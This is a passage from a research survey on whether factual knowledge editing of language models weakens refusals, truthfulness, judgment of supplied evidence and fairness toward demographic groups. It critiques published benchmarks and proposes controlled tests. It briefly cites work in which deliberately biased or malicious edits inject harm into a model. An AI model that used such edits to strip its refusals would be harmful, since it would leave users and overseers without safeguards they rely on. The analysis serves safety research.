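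Developers can at least inspect and reverse GRACE's edits. Each entry is stored separately from the model's original weights. If an entry weakens a refusal, deleting it restores the original behavior for the requests it affected, unless another entry also covers them.

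## Refusals, toxicity and judgment of evidence after factual edits

Researchers can infer from an editor's design where refusals are at risk, but they have to test edited models to find out whether refusals get worse. Few have done so. In 2024, Li and colleagues scored edited Llama 2 and Mistral models on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. Suresh and Hariharan included XSTest in their long AlphaEdit runs, and Anand measured how edited models choose between a remembered answer and one in a supplied document.

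### TruthfulQA and ToxiGen

Li and colleagues made CounterFact edits to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, mostly one fact at a time. They conclude that even a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety. These are some of the chat models' scores, with TruthfulQA accuracy followed by ToxiGen accuracy, in percent:

| Editor | Edits | Llama 2 chat | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
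| None | 0 | 30.2 / 51.8 | 39.2 / 49.0 |
| ROME | 20 | 29.1 / 48.7 | 38.7 / 47.4 |
| ROME | 50 | 25.0 / 49.6 | 26.4 / 45.0 |
| ROME | 100 | 29.7 / 51.4 | 28.3 / 52.5 |
| MEMIT | 20 | 30.0 / 50.2 | 39.2 / 49.1 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 28.2 / 51.5 | 38.1 / 47.7 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 24.7 / 49.0 | 23.5 / 58.4 |
| MEND | 1,000 | 29.5 / 50.6 | Not tested |

The changes after 20 edits were small, with ROME and MEMIT lowering TruthfulQA scores by at most 1.1 points and ToxiGen scores by at most 3.1 across all four models. By 50 edits, ROME had lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5 points on Llama 2 chat and by almost 13 on Mistral Instruct. But Mistral had also got worse at other things, and its score on a common-sense test fell from 66% to 46%. Fifty MEMIT edits left Mistral's common-sense score almost unchanged and lowered its TruthfulQA score by only one point.

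The best evidence that editing can reduce truthfulness separately from general knowledge comes from 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 chat. After the edits, the model answered 45 fewer of TruthfulQA's 817 questions correctly, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.3 points. One possible reason is that the edits came from CounterFact, whose facts are all false, and inserting 100 of them might make a model more likely to repeat other falsehoods.

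Results from Ikram and colleagues fit this explanation only partly. After 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.5% on TruthfulQA when the facts came from CounterFact and 50.2% when they were real updates from WikiBigEdit, compared with 50.7% before editing. However, the CounterFact edits also lowered its MMLU score more. With CrispEdit-Seq, the model instead scored higher on TruthfulQA after CounterFact edits (56.6%) than after WikiBigEdit edits (50.4%).

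Base Llama 2 had little room to get worse on TruthfulQA. An editor called KN, which changes individual neurons, reduced the model's MMLU score to zero within 10 edits. The edited model still scored 23.5% on TruthfulQA, down from 25.2% before editing.

ToxiGen is even less informative here. Li and colleagues used it to test whether models could classify statements as hateful or benign, and many of the ruined models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if some models called every statement hateful and others called every statement benign. All four unedited models scored between 42% and 52%, so a model could have beaten them by always giving the more common answer.

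This helps explain why a damaged model sometimes scores higher. After 100 ROME edits, base Llama 2 got almost nothing right on MMLU, but its ToxiGen score rose from 42.8% to 49.8% and its TruthfulQA score from 25.2% to 27.3%. Li and colleagues noticed such gains and suspect, probably correctly, that editing had disrupted the model's knowledge. But if a ruined model can gain points on these tests, a small drop isn't good evidence of lost safety either.

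The published scores also seem to contain errors. For base Llama 2, the scores for PMET, a relative of MEMIT, match ROME's at every step from 5 to 100 edits, apart from one difference of 0.0001. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce such a close match, especially since ROME had destroyed the model's general abilities by 100 edits and PMET had left them intact. Nearly all the ToxiGen scores also correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 817, the number of TruthfulQA questions, although the paper lists 940 ToxiGen statements.

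MEND's scores were the steadiest, and neither had fallen by more than 1.3 points after 1,000 edits to Llama 2 chat. But in other tests MEND kept models stable by barely editing them, and Li and colleagues focused on general abilities instead of checking whether the edits worked.

A more basic problem is that neither test includes requests that a model should refuse. A chat model could stop refusing harmful requests altogether and still recognize a hateful statement. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which was harmless only because they could no longer give a meaningful answer. The paper's conclusion is broader than its results, which support only the claim that 50 to 100 edits with ROME or MEMIT can make a model less truthful, often along with general damage.

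### XSTest in long AlphaEdit runs

XSTest does measure refusals directly. Suresh and Hariharan ran it after every 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, up to 10,000. These are some of the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Unedited | 1,000 edits | 3,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
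| GPT-J | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Llama3-8B's score dropped from 0.84 to 0.33 between 5,000 and 6,000 edits and stayed there. Suresh and Hariharan conclude that long runs of edits weaken the model's refusals. But, as on the film-review test, a model that treated every prompt alike would also score 0.33.

Suppose half the prompts are harmful and a model refuses all of them, harmful and harmless. Half of its refusals are correct, so its precision is 1/2. It misses no harmful prompt, so its recall is 1. Its F1 score for refusing is therefore

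2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3

The model never answers, so its F1 score for answering is 0, and the average of the two scores is 1/3. A model that answered every prompt would also get 1/3, as would a model that wrote only nonsense, if the scoring counted all of it as answers or all of it as refusals.

After 6,000 edits, Llama3-8B could therefore have been helping with every harmful request or refusing every request, including harmless ones. Only the first would be dangerous, and we can't tell from a single combined score which happened. The model's BoolQ score had also collapsed by then, so a general failure seems more likely than a specific loss of refusals. Separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts and a few sample answers would help settle this.

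Before the collapse, XSTest fell from 0.84 to 0.70 over the first 3,000 edits, while MMLU hardly changed (0.61 to 0.60). This is weak evidence that the model was getting worse at deciding what to refuse while its other abilities held up, because XSTest was back at 0.84 after 5,000 edits, and it seems unlikely that 2,000 more edits would have repaired real damage.

The dip may be noise from a single run. The full XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, so a model that responded the same way to every prompt would score 0.36 or 0.31, depending on the response. The repeated scores of 0.33 suggest that the researchers used a smaller, balanced sample, which would make the results noisier. In any case, a score that returns to its starting point and then collapses doesn't fit their description of a progressive loss.

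The other three models provide little evidence about refusals. GPT-J and GPT2-XL date from before developers routinely trained models to refuse harmful requests, so they had no refusal training for editing to damage. Llama3.2-3B scored only 0.39 before any editing, so it already wasn't reliably separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Suresh and Hariharan note that all the models ended with similar scores and suggest that refusals may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is. A more likely explanation is that all four models responded to every prompt in the same way.

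There seem to be no other direct tests of refusals after ordinary factual edits with AlphaEdit, CrispEdit or WISE. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) reports tests of WISE on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but those edits were meant to make the model handle harmful prompts better. The paper includes a useful check of whether the model still follows harmless instructions afterward, but it doesn't show how factual edits affect refusals. Research on deliberately harmful edits, such as *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), concerns attacks rather than side effects.

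### Choosing between memory and a document

Many systems give a model retrieved documents, and the model has to handle any that contradict its memory. Anand tested whether editing 1,000 facts changes how a model handles such contradictions for unedited facts.

For each question, Anand compared the probabilities of two fixed answers: the one the unedited model gives from memory, and a rival answer. With q as the question and c as the supplied passage, the measure is

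M = log P(rival | q, c) − log P(remembered | q, c)

Suppose a passage places Gazi University in Izmir. If the model gives Izmir a probability of 0.6 and Ankara 0.3, M is log 2, or 0.69, so the model favors the passage. If the probabilities are reversed, M is −0.69 and the model favors its memory. Because M compares fixed answers, changes in the model's writing style or in how readily it answers don't affect the result.

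Each question came with four passages:

- One agreed with the model's memory.
- One presented the rival answer as a genuine update.
- One stated the rival answer as a plain, false claim.
- One backed the rival answer with an unsupported appeal to authority.

The test questions shared no subjects with the edits. Anand started with 500 and kept the 174 that the unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly and confidently with three prompt formats.

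The average preference was a poor summary because, in a pilot with LoRA, some preferences moved toward the passage and others toward memory, so the changes partly canceled. The standard deviation of the preferences fell from 12.08 to 5.56, meaning the model's preference varied much less from fact to fact.

A smaller spread isn't necessarily harmful, so Anand also measured whether the model was still more reliable when its preference was stronger. This matters if a system should abstain when the model is unsure. Anand sorted the decisions from most to least confident and computed the error rate as more of them were included. The area under the resulting curve, AURC, is roughly the average of those error rates, so lower is better.

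Suppose a model gets one of four decisions wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. AURC averages the error rates over its most confident one, two, three and four decisions. If the mistake is its least confident decision, those rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.06. If the mistake is its most confident decision, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.52. Halving every preference would reduce the spread of the preferences without changing AURC, because their order would stay the same.

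These are the main results after 1,000 CounterFact edits, with two of the random weight changes for comparison. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread, relative to unedited | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random, same size as the edits | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
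| Random, most severe | 0.3725 | 25.97 | Not given | 0.088 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but reduced the spread by 36%. Among the quarter of decisions that the model was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. AURC rose by about the same amount with LoRA and MEMIT, although LoRA made the model favor its memory more and MEMIT made it favor the passages more. Too much or too little trust in the passages therefore doesn't fully explain the harm.

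### How strong the evidence is

Anand treats the LoRA result as the clearest, but it may rest on a small sample. Every MMLU score in the study is a multiple of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. The unchanged score would then mean 251 correct answers both times, and a sample of that size could easily miss a true change of two or three points.

The larger problem is that LoRA tripled the model's perplexity. The most severe random damage raised perplexity almost as much and raised AURC by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for LoRA. If perplexity is the better measure of general damage, such damage could account for most of LoRA's effect on AURC.

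MEMIT provides stronger evidence because it raised AURC by nearly as much while perplexity rose only to 11.49. Anand also compared MEMIT with random changes that did slightly more general damage (MMLU score 0.565, perplexity 12.44). When passages made plain false claims, the spread relative to the unedited model was 0.37 lower with MEMIT than with the random changes (95% interval 0.28 to 0.45). The gap was smaller but still clear for the other two kinds of conflicting passages, and there was no clear difference when the passage agreed with the model's memory.

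Another control used the same editing procedure but trained each edit toward the answer for a different fact. With aggressive LoRA settings, 100 of these scrambled edits reduced the spread to 0.45 of its original size, and the real edits reduced it to 0.49. Anand therefore regards the aggressive LoRA result as an artifact of fine-tuning. At 1,000 edits, the scrambled versions badly damaged the model, so this control can't show whether MEMIT's effect depends on the content of the edits. The list of tested models includes no scrambled version of the gentle LoRA run.

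Anand also tested where MEMIT's effect comes from by saving its changes to five layers and adding them back to the original model in different combinations:

| Changes applied | Spread, relative to unedited |
|---|---|
| All five layers | 0.62 |
| Any one layer | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Any four layers | 0.79 to 0.85 |

Each layer's change has almost no effect alone, but together the changes reduce the spread by 38%. AlphaEdit's projection and MEMIT's penalty both work one layer at a time, so their edits could still do harm in combination even if each layer's change looks harmless.

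The edits also made ordinary answers less accurate. Anand gave each model the same three documents per question: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.1% after LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT edits. Real searches would rarely return such contradictory documents, so this stress test probably overstates the losses a user would see.

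The measure was less useful for individual facts. After LoRA edits, a model's preferences were a better predictor of which questions it would get wrong than its confidence before editing (0.701 compared with 0.523, where 0.5 is chance). After MEMIT edits, its preferences were little better than chance (0.513) and worse than its confidence before editing (0.603).

The effect also appeared with paraphrased questions, with ZsRE edits and on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The ZsRE result makes it less likely that CounterFact's false facts were the only cause, but it is based on only 66 questions. On Mistral, applying the same 1,000 edits in different orders raised AURC by between 0.047 and 0.149, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

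The test's standard for good evidence is also open to question, because the supposedly genuine update and the false claim assert the same answer, and the model can distinguish them only by their wording. A model that became less likely to accept anything worded as an update would score worse, even though such caution is sometimes sensible. MEMIT clearly changed how the model responds to different kinds of passages, but it's less clear that the model lost a general ability to judge evidence.

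The study provides no usable answer for AlphaEdit because the edited model had collapsed. Three orders of the same edits gave MMLU scores of 0.275, 0.245 and 0.518, the first two of which are close to random guessing. Larger batches helped, and batches of 200 gave a score of 0.575. Anand estimated the preserved-key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have contributed to the collapse, although MEMIT used the same statistics and did not collapse. As with Llama3.2-3B, the collapse did not show in the editing scores.

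### Which editors have been tested

A better test of refusals would start with a chat model that refuses reliably and stop well before its general abilities fail. It would report harmful and harmless prompts separately and compare the edits with random weight changes, as Anand did. No one seems to have done this with any editor. The table shows the tests described above, all made after factual edits:

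| Editor | Refusing harmful requests | Recognizing hateful statements | Avoiding misconceptions | Judging supplied evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | None found | Up to 100 edits | Up to 100 edits | None found |
| MEMIT | None found | Up to 100 edits | Up to 3,000 edits | 1,000 edits, clear harm |
| MEND | None found | Up to 1,000 edits | Up to 3,000 edits | None found |
| LoRA | None found | None found | 3,000 edits | 1,000 edits, harm partly explained by general damage |
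| AlphaEdit | Up to 10,000 edits, unclear after 5,000 | None found | 3,000 edits | 1,000 edits, but the model had collapsed |
| CrispEdit | None found | None found | 3,000 edits | None found |
| RECT, PRUNE, BetaEdit, GEdit, FisherEdit | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| SERAC, GRACE, MELO, WISE | None found | None found | None found | None found |

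## Bias toward demographic groups after factual edits

An edit that changes one person's citizenship could also make a model less reliable about other people, and might affect some groups more than others. An ordinary specificity score would hide this because it averages over everyone. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) splits the results by race, gender and geographic origin. It tests MEND, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, which trains on the new fact but limits how much each weight can change.

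### Edits to facts about people

The SeeSaw-CF dataset has 3,516 edits to people's native language, birthplace, citizenship, gender or field of work. For 2,108 of these edits, it includes prompts about the same property of other people. For example, one edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, a mathematician, from Dutch to English. The edited model then has to complete "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is".

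Obama is in the test because he already has the edit's new answer. For each edit, Halevy and colleagues looked up as many as 100 men and 100 women like this in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used its ethnic-group entries to assign race and geographic origin. Their measure is the probability of the person's correct answer minus the probability of the edit's old answer:

D = P(English) − P(Dutch)

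They report how much D changes after the edit. If the model gave English 0.60 and Dutch 0.05 before the edit, and 0.50 and 0.10 after it, D falls from 0.55 to 0.40, a change of −0.15.

With this choice of people, an edit that spreads too widely can raise scores. For example, an edit that made the model name English as everyone's native language would raise Obama's score. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts avoid this problem because their subjects share the edit's old answer. Halevy and colleagues count only falls in score as harm, but a rise is also a change to something the edit should have left alone.

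MEND's edits to gender raised D on GPT-J by about 0.9 or more for every racial group tested. GPT-J already ranked the correct gender first for nearly everyone, so after the edit it must have given the gender set by the edit a probability of around 0.9 or higher. It would probably have done the same for people of the other gender, whom the test leaves out.

### Three editors on GPT-J

These are the average changes in D by race. Negative numbers mean that the model became less confident in the correct answer.

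| Edited property | Editor | Black | East Asian | Jewish | Latine | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Fine-tuning | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Language | MEND | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Language | MEMIT | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Citizenship | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Citizenship | MEND | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
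| Citizenship | MEMIT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Birthplace | Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Birthplace | MEND | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Birthplace | MEMIT | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

MEND's citizenship edits showed the clearest gap, lowering D by 0.22 for East Asian people and 0.03 for white people. By region, D fell by 0.28 for East Asia, 0.20 for Africa and 0.02 for North America. The new answer spreading to other people can't explain these drops, because that would have raised D.

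The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. Fine-tuning and MEND lowered the model's confidence about white people's birthplaces about as much as for Black and Jewish people. Across the 15 combinations of five properties and three editors, confidence fell by a statistically significant amount in 7 for white people and in 5 each for Black and Jewish people. Group sizes probably affect these counts, because a fall of 0.01 was significant for white people while a fall of 0.09 was not for Latine people. Results for men and women differed by at most 0.013.

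MEND's KL penalty and MEMIT's penalty on preserved keys are meant to prevent such changes, yet both editors shifted the model's confidence for some groups. MEMIT looks safer mainly because its changes were more often increases. Its citizenship edits raised D by 0.23 for South Asian people, as large a change as MEND's decrease for East Asian people. Fine-tuning's citizenship edits caused smaller changes, but this isn't strong evidence of safety, because fine-tuning often failed to make the edit in a spot-check.

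Neither penalty was designed to treat demographic groups equally. Both are averages, so an editor could disturb the model's information about people who rarely appear in the calibration data while barely increasing either penalty.

Edits also made the model worse at recalling other facts about the edited person. Before editing, GPT-J named people's field of work correctly 24% of the time. After an edit to the person's gender, this fell to 17% with fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. These figures don't show whether the wrong answers followed gender stereotypes.

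### MEMIT on five models

Halevy and colleagues then used MEMIT on four more models with about 7 billion parameters each. They counted each combination of group and property as a case, which gives 73 cases per model, although some cases had no people in them. The third column below gives the largest statistically significant fall for any racial or regional group.

| Model | Cases where confidence fell | Largest fall in D |
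|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 | 17 | 0.005 |
| Llama 2 chat | 10 | 0.005 |
| Mistral | 19 | 0.010 |
| Mistral Instruct | 22 | 0.014 |

The paper describes Mistral Instruct as the most affected model, but GPT-J had a much larger fall. In the four newer models, the falls were about one percentage point of probability or less. GPT-J's scores are rounded to two decimal places, so falls as small as those in Llama 2 may not have been counted. With tens of thousands of prompts per property, a tiny change can be statistically significant.

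According to the paper's abstract, edited models become less confident specifically about Asian and African people. MEND's citizenship results on GPT-J fit that description, but the counts for MEMIT mostly don't. Excluding empty cases, confidence after MEMIT edits fell in 4 of 15 cases for people of African origin and 2 of 21 for East Asian origin, compared with 8 of 25 for Western European origin. It fell in 10 of 25 cases for Black people and 9 of 25 for white people. Middle Eastern origin had the highest rate, at 7 of 16.

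Halevy and colleagues also conclude that gender edits significantly reduce confidence in the genders of Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and African people, but their scores show no such fall. The mistake probably comes from a table that gives GPT-J's regional results for gender, citizenship and birthplace with the opposite sign from another table in the paper. The number of falls the paper reports matches the version with positive numbers.

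### Sexism and xenophobia in longer text

The strongest evidence of harmful content comes from text that GPT-J generated about people before and after MEMIT edits. Three annotators in the United States compared 252 pairs of texts and scored each of seven flaws as more present before the edit (−1), equally present (0) or more present after it (1).

- After 74 edits to gender, the average score for sexism was 0.51.
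- After 91 edits to citizenship, the average was 0.17 for xenophobia, 0.08 for unprompted religious content, 0.06 for racism and 0.05 for classism.
- After 87 edits to field of work, no flaw increased significantly.

Some of the generated text was dehumanizing. After an edit to the gender of the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow, the model called him "a female cat". Halevy and colleagues point out that transgender women may need this kind of edit, so the harm could particularly affect them.

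Most of the gender edits changed men into women, and most of the citizenship edits gave Europeans citizenship of countries in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. The annotators' definition of sexism includes linking women with certain professions and dwelling on their family lives, so it is much more likely to apply to a text about a woman. GPT-J may have written about the edited person the way it already wrote about women. The study doesn't test this by comparing the edited model's text with the unedited model's text about real women in the same fields. The "female cat" is harder to explain this way and looks more like damage from the edit.

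The annotators also knew which text came from the edited model, which could have influenced their scores. All three agreed on sexism for 79% of the pairs. They rated only MEMIT's output, partly because MEND's was often incoherent, so the human ratings can't show which editor produces the most harmful text.

GPT-3.5 rated a larger set of 59,520 pairs, covering MEMIT and fine-tuning. Its ratings showed more xenophobia after both, with average scores of 0.19 for MEMIT and 0.06 for fine-tuning, but almost no change in sexism or racism. These averages cover all kinds of edits, so they may understate the effect of the gender edits.

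### Lost knowledge or new bias

The changes in D are failures of preservation, because the facts about the other people hadn't changed. It's less clear why the edits affected some groups more than others.

One possible explanation is that the model knew less about some groups before the edit. Suppose it chooses between two countries, and an edit lowers the log odds of the correct one by 0.5 for everyone. If the model gave someone's correct country a probability of 0.95 before the edit, the probability falls to 0.92 and D falls by 0.06. If it started at 0.60, the probability falls to 0.48 and D falls by 0.25. D falls about four times as much for the fact the model was less sure of, even though the edit changed the log odds equally for every group.

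MEND's results fit this explanation fairly well. Confidence fell for Black and East Asian people who were citizens of African and Asian countries, but held up for citizens of North American countries regardless of race. Country therefore seems to matter more than race here, and Halevy and colleagues suggest that GPT-J saw more training data about North America. The evidence is limited, however, because 77 of the dataset's 90 citizenship answers are European, six are Asian and two are African.

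In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to insert false facts into four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They then retested each model on connected facts it had previously answered correctly. The models were more likely to get a fact wrong if its answer was popular, meaning that many other facts point to it. If that held for MEND, people from the most heavily documented countries might be at greater risk. This study and the one by Halevy and colleagues could both be right, because they use different editors, and one counts wrong answers while the other measures probabilities. Still, an unequal effect can't simply be attributed to one group being less familiar. Testing that explanation would require each person's score before the edit, and Halevy and colleagues publish only the changes in D.

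The results for other people provide little evidence of new bias in the sense of a model portraying a group less favorably. A model can become less confident about Nigerians' citizenship without portraying Nigerians more negatively. But it would still serve Nigerian users less well, which is unfair whatever the cause.

Biased edits seem to have broader effects. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that inserting a single stereotyped sentence into Llama3-8B with ROME or fine-tuning raised its bias scores on questions about other groups too. Those scores count every answer except "unknown" as biased, and the edits replaced "unknown" with a group's name, so the scores may have risen partly because the model learned to guess more often.

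### No fairness tests of the newer editors

No published work seems to test demographic fairness after neutral factual edits with AlphaEdit, CrispEdit, SERAC, GRACE or WISE. Neither Suresh and Hariharan's follow-up to AlphaEdit nor the CrispEdit experiments included such a test. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes WISE and 127 deliberately biased statements, but it measures whether the edits succeed and whether unrelated answers stay the same. Debiasing research, such as *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025), edits the bias itself rather than neutral facts.

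*Moir* (2026) gives reason to expect that the choice of calibration data could affect fairness. When AlphaEdit used Wikipedia text to determine what to preserve in Qwen3, the model's mathematics and programming scores fell almost to zero. With a different calibration set, they stayed near their original level. The choice could also affect how well a model's knowledge about particular groups is preserved, but *Moir* measures only general abilities.

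### The smallest adequate test

A useful test wouldn't need to be very large. It would need these parts:

1. **Neutral edits.** The edits should concern things like company headquarters, so that they don't mention anyone's race, gender or nationality. A few hundred would do, as long as the model's general abilities remain intact.
2. **Matched people.** Each person in one group needs a counterpart in the other with the same occupation and a similar birth date, amount of documentation and pre-edit confidence. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (2021) compares biographies in matched pairs in a similar way.
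3. **Questions about treatment as well as facts.** For example, the model could choose between job applicants who differ only in ethnicity. Refusals to choose should count separately from choices that favor a group.
4. **An unedited control.** The original model answers the same questions, which shows how large the gap between groups was before any editing.
5. **A random-perturbation control.** Random changes of the same size in the same layers show how much of the effect any disturbance would cause.

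Matching on documentation matters because it can vary widely between groups. *SQuIREL* (2026) rated how fully Wikidata describes writers and put only 1% of Nigerian writers in its richest category, compared with 15% of British women and 24% of British men. If a gap disappears once the pairs have equal pre-edit confidence, differences in what the model had learned probably caused it, whereas something about the group itself more likely caused a gap that remains.

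The main result would be the gap that editing causes beyond the gap from random changes:

extra gap = (A_edit − B_edit) − (A_random − B_random)

where A and B are the average changes for the two groups. Suppose confidence falls by 0.06 for group A and 0.02 for group B after editing, and by 0.03 and 0.01 after random changes. The extra gap is −0.04 + 0.02 = −0.02, so editing puts group A at a further disadvantage of 0.02.

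If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.84 × (0.2/0.02)² = 784 pairs. This assumes the pairs are independent, but pairs tested on the same edited model are all affected by whatever went wrong with it. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with several sets of edits and treat each set as one observation.

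Anand adjusted the unedited model's overall confidence to match the edited model's, a control that would also help here. With it, an edit that only made the model less certain about everything would not look like bias.

SERAC and GRACE need a different random control because they don't change the model's weights. For SERAC, researchers could send the same share of questions to the second model but choose them at random, and for GRACE they could apply stored values to random questions. They should also record how often questions about each group match an edit, since a router that confuses unfamiliar names more often would give some groups more wrong answers even though the original model is unchanged.

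## Whether facts can be edited apart from dispositions

If a model keeps its facts apart from its dispositions, developers could update the facts every week without worrying about refusals or fairness. The argument that this is possible has three premises:

1. An edit acts on keys that are specific to one fact.
2. Constraints can hold the model's other outputs fixed.
3. Most behavior survives a moderate number of edits.

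Together, these results suggest that models store facts and dispositions separately enough for editing methods to change one without the other. A critic could reply that both depend on the same weights and that standard tests miss the damage edits cause.

Two keys can use the same weights without interfering, which weakens the argument from shared weights. Suppose a matrix has a single row of two numbers, a fact has the key (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request has the key (0.8, −0.6). Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the row changes both numbers, which both keys use. The fact's output rises by 1, but the request's output changes by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the request's key were (0.96, 0.28), its output would rise by 0.8. The interference depends on how much the keys overlap, which nobody seems to have measured for facts and refusals.

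### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

The keys that ROME and MEMIT use are not specific enough to support the argument. Both methods compute the key at the last token of the subject's name, before the prompt specifies which fact it is about. An edit to Gazi University's location therefore uses a key for the university in general. A request for help with burning down Gazi University may produce a similar key, although the words before the name affect it somewhat.

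Even a very specific edit wouldn't show that the model stores the fact in the edited weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing to find where GPT-J carried 652 facts, then edited each fact with ROME at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had found there.

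One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for paraphrases and neighboring facts, where scores probably vary more. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at other layers. If so, an editor can change a fact without changing the weights where the model originally stored it.

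Dispositions can be just as hard to locate in a model. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units within its attention layers. With a standard editing method, heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked far better than random ones. When the researchers searched for the best edit at each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as training across all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were enough on their own.

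These experiments cover one disposition in one small model, and they changed attention, which most methods for editing facts do not change. They still make it risky to infer from a successful edit that facts and dispositions are stored separately. If many parts of a model can control truthfulness and many layers can control a fact, an edit to either one could be made in a place that also affects the other.

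*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) gives more direct evidence that refusals depend on MLP weights, the kind that factual editors change. When researchers moved weights from models trained to refuse harmful requests into counterparts without that training, the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal behavior as the attention weights. Size may explain part of the difference, since MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. The effects also didn't simply add up, and moving more MLP blocks sometimes reduced refusals. An edit that looks harmless in one layer could therefore affect refusals when combined with other edits.

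### Holding other outputs fixed

Constraints can hold selected outputs fixed, mostly because the layer has enough dimensions. In Llama-3-8B, an exact projection can preserve the outputs for any sample of fewer than 14,336 keys and still change the output for another key, provided that key isn't a weighted sum of the sampled ones. This would work even if the keys were random and the matrix thoroughly mixed facts and refusals. So when an edit preserves 1,000 calibration answers, we learn that the layer has enough dimensions for the edit, but we learn little about how the model organizes what it stores.

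In practice, AlphaEdit's usual projector removes so few directions that it can't explain much of the behavior that survives.

There is good evidence that a model's general abilities survive moderate editing. The evidence that refusals survive comes mainly from a noisy score for one capable chat model. Moderate editing did damage behavior in at least one case, where Anand found that MEMIT made a model worse at handling conflicting documents but barely changed its exam score.

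### Four explanations for partial success

Suppose that refusals really do survive a few hundred factual edits. Separate storage would explain this, but so would three other possibilities. The edits might be too small to disturb much, the calibration text might happen to exercise whatever refusals depend on, or the tests might be too coarse to detect the damage. The four explanations make different predictions:

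| Explanation | Random weight changes of the same size | Different calibration text | A more sensitive test of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Harm refusals more than the edits do | Makes little difference | Still finds little harm |
| Small total change | Do about as little harm as the edits | Makes little difference | Finds slight harm that grows with the size of the change |
| Calibration text covers refusals | Harm refusals more than the edits do | Changes how well refusals survive | Finds little harm if the text covers refusals |
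| Coarse tests | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Finds harm that earlier tests missed |

A more sensitive test could measure the probability of refusing each harmful request instead of counting refusals. If an edit lowered that probability from 0.99 to 0.70, the model would still refuse every time if it always gave its most likely response, but users who sampled its responses would get help with the request about 30% of the time.

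Nobody seems to have made these comparisons for refusals. The closest evidence comes from work on conflicting documents, where factual edits did a lot of harm and random changes of the same size did almost none. For the ability to handle such documents, this counts against both separate storage and small size as explanations. The exam, whose score did not change, is an example of a coarse test. For general abilities, the *Moir* experiments suggest that the calibration text can matter a lot.

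The explanations can also be true together. A model might store most facts and most refusals in different places, with just enough overlap for damage to appear after thousands of edits. The separation would then be a matter of degree, and it would be useful for a developer to know how many edits of a given kind a particular refusal can withstand.

The success of external memories such as SERAC isn't evidence about how the original model stores facts or refusals, so it doesn't help to choose between these explanations. SERAC passes questions that match no stored edit to the original model, so it would preserve those answers even if every weight in that model contributed equally to facts and refusals.

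### Edits aimed at refusals

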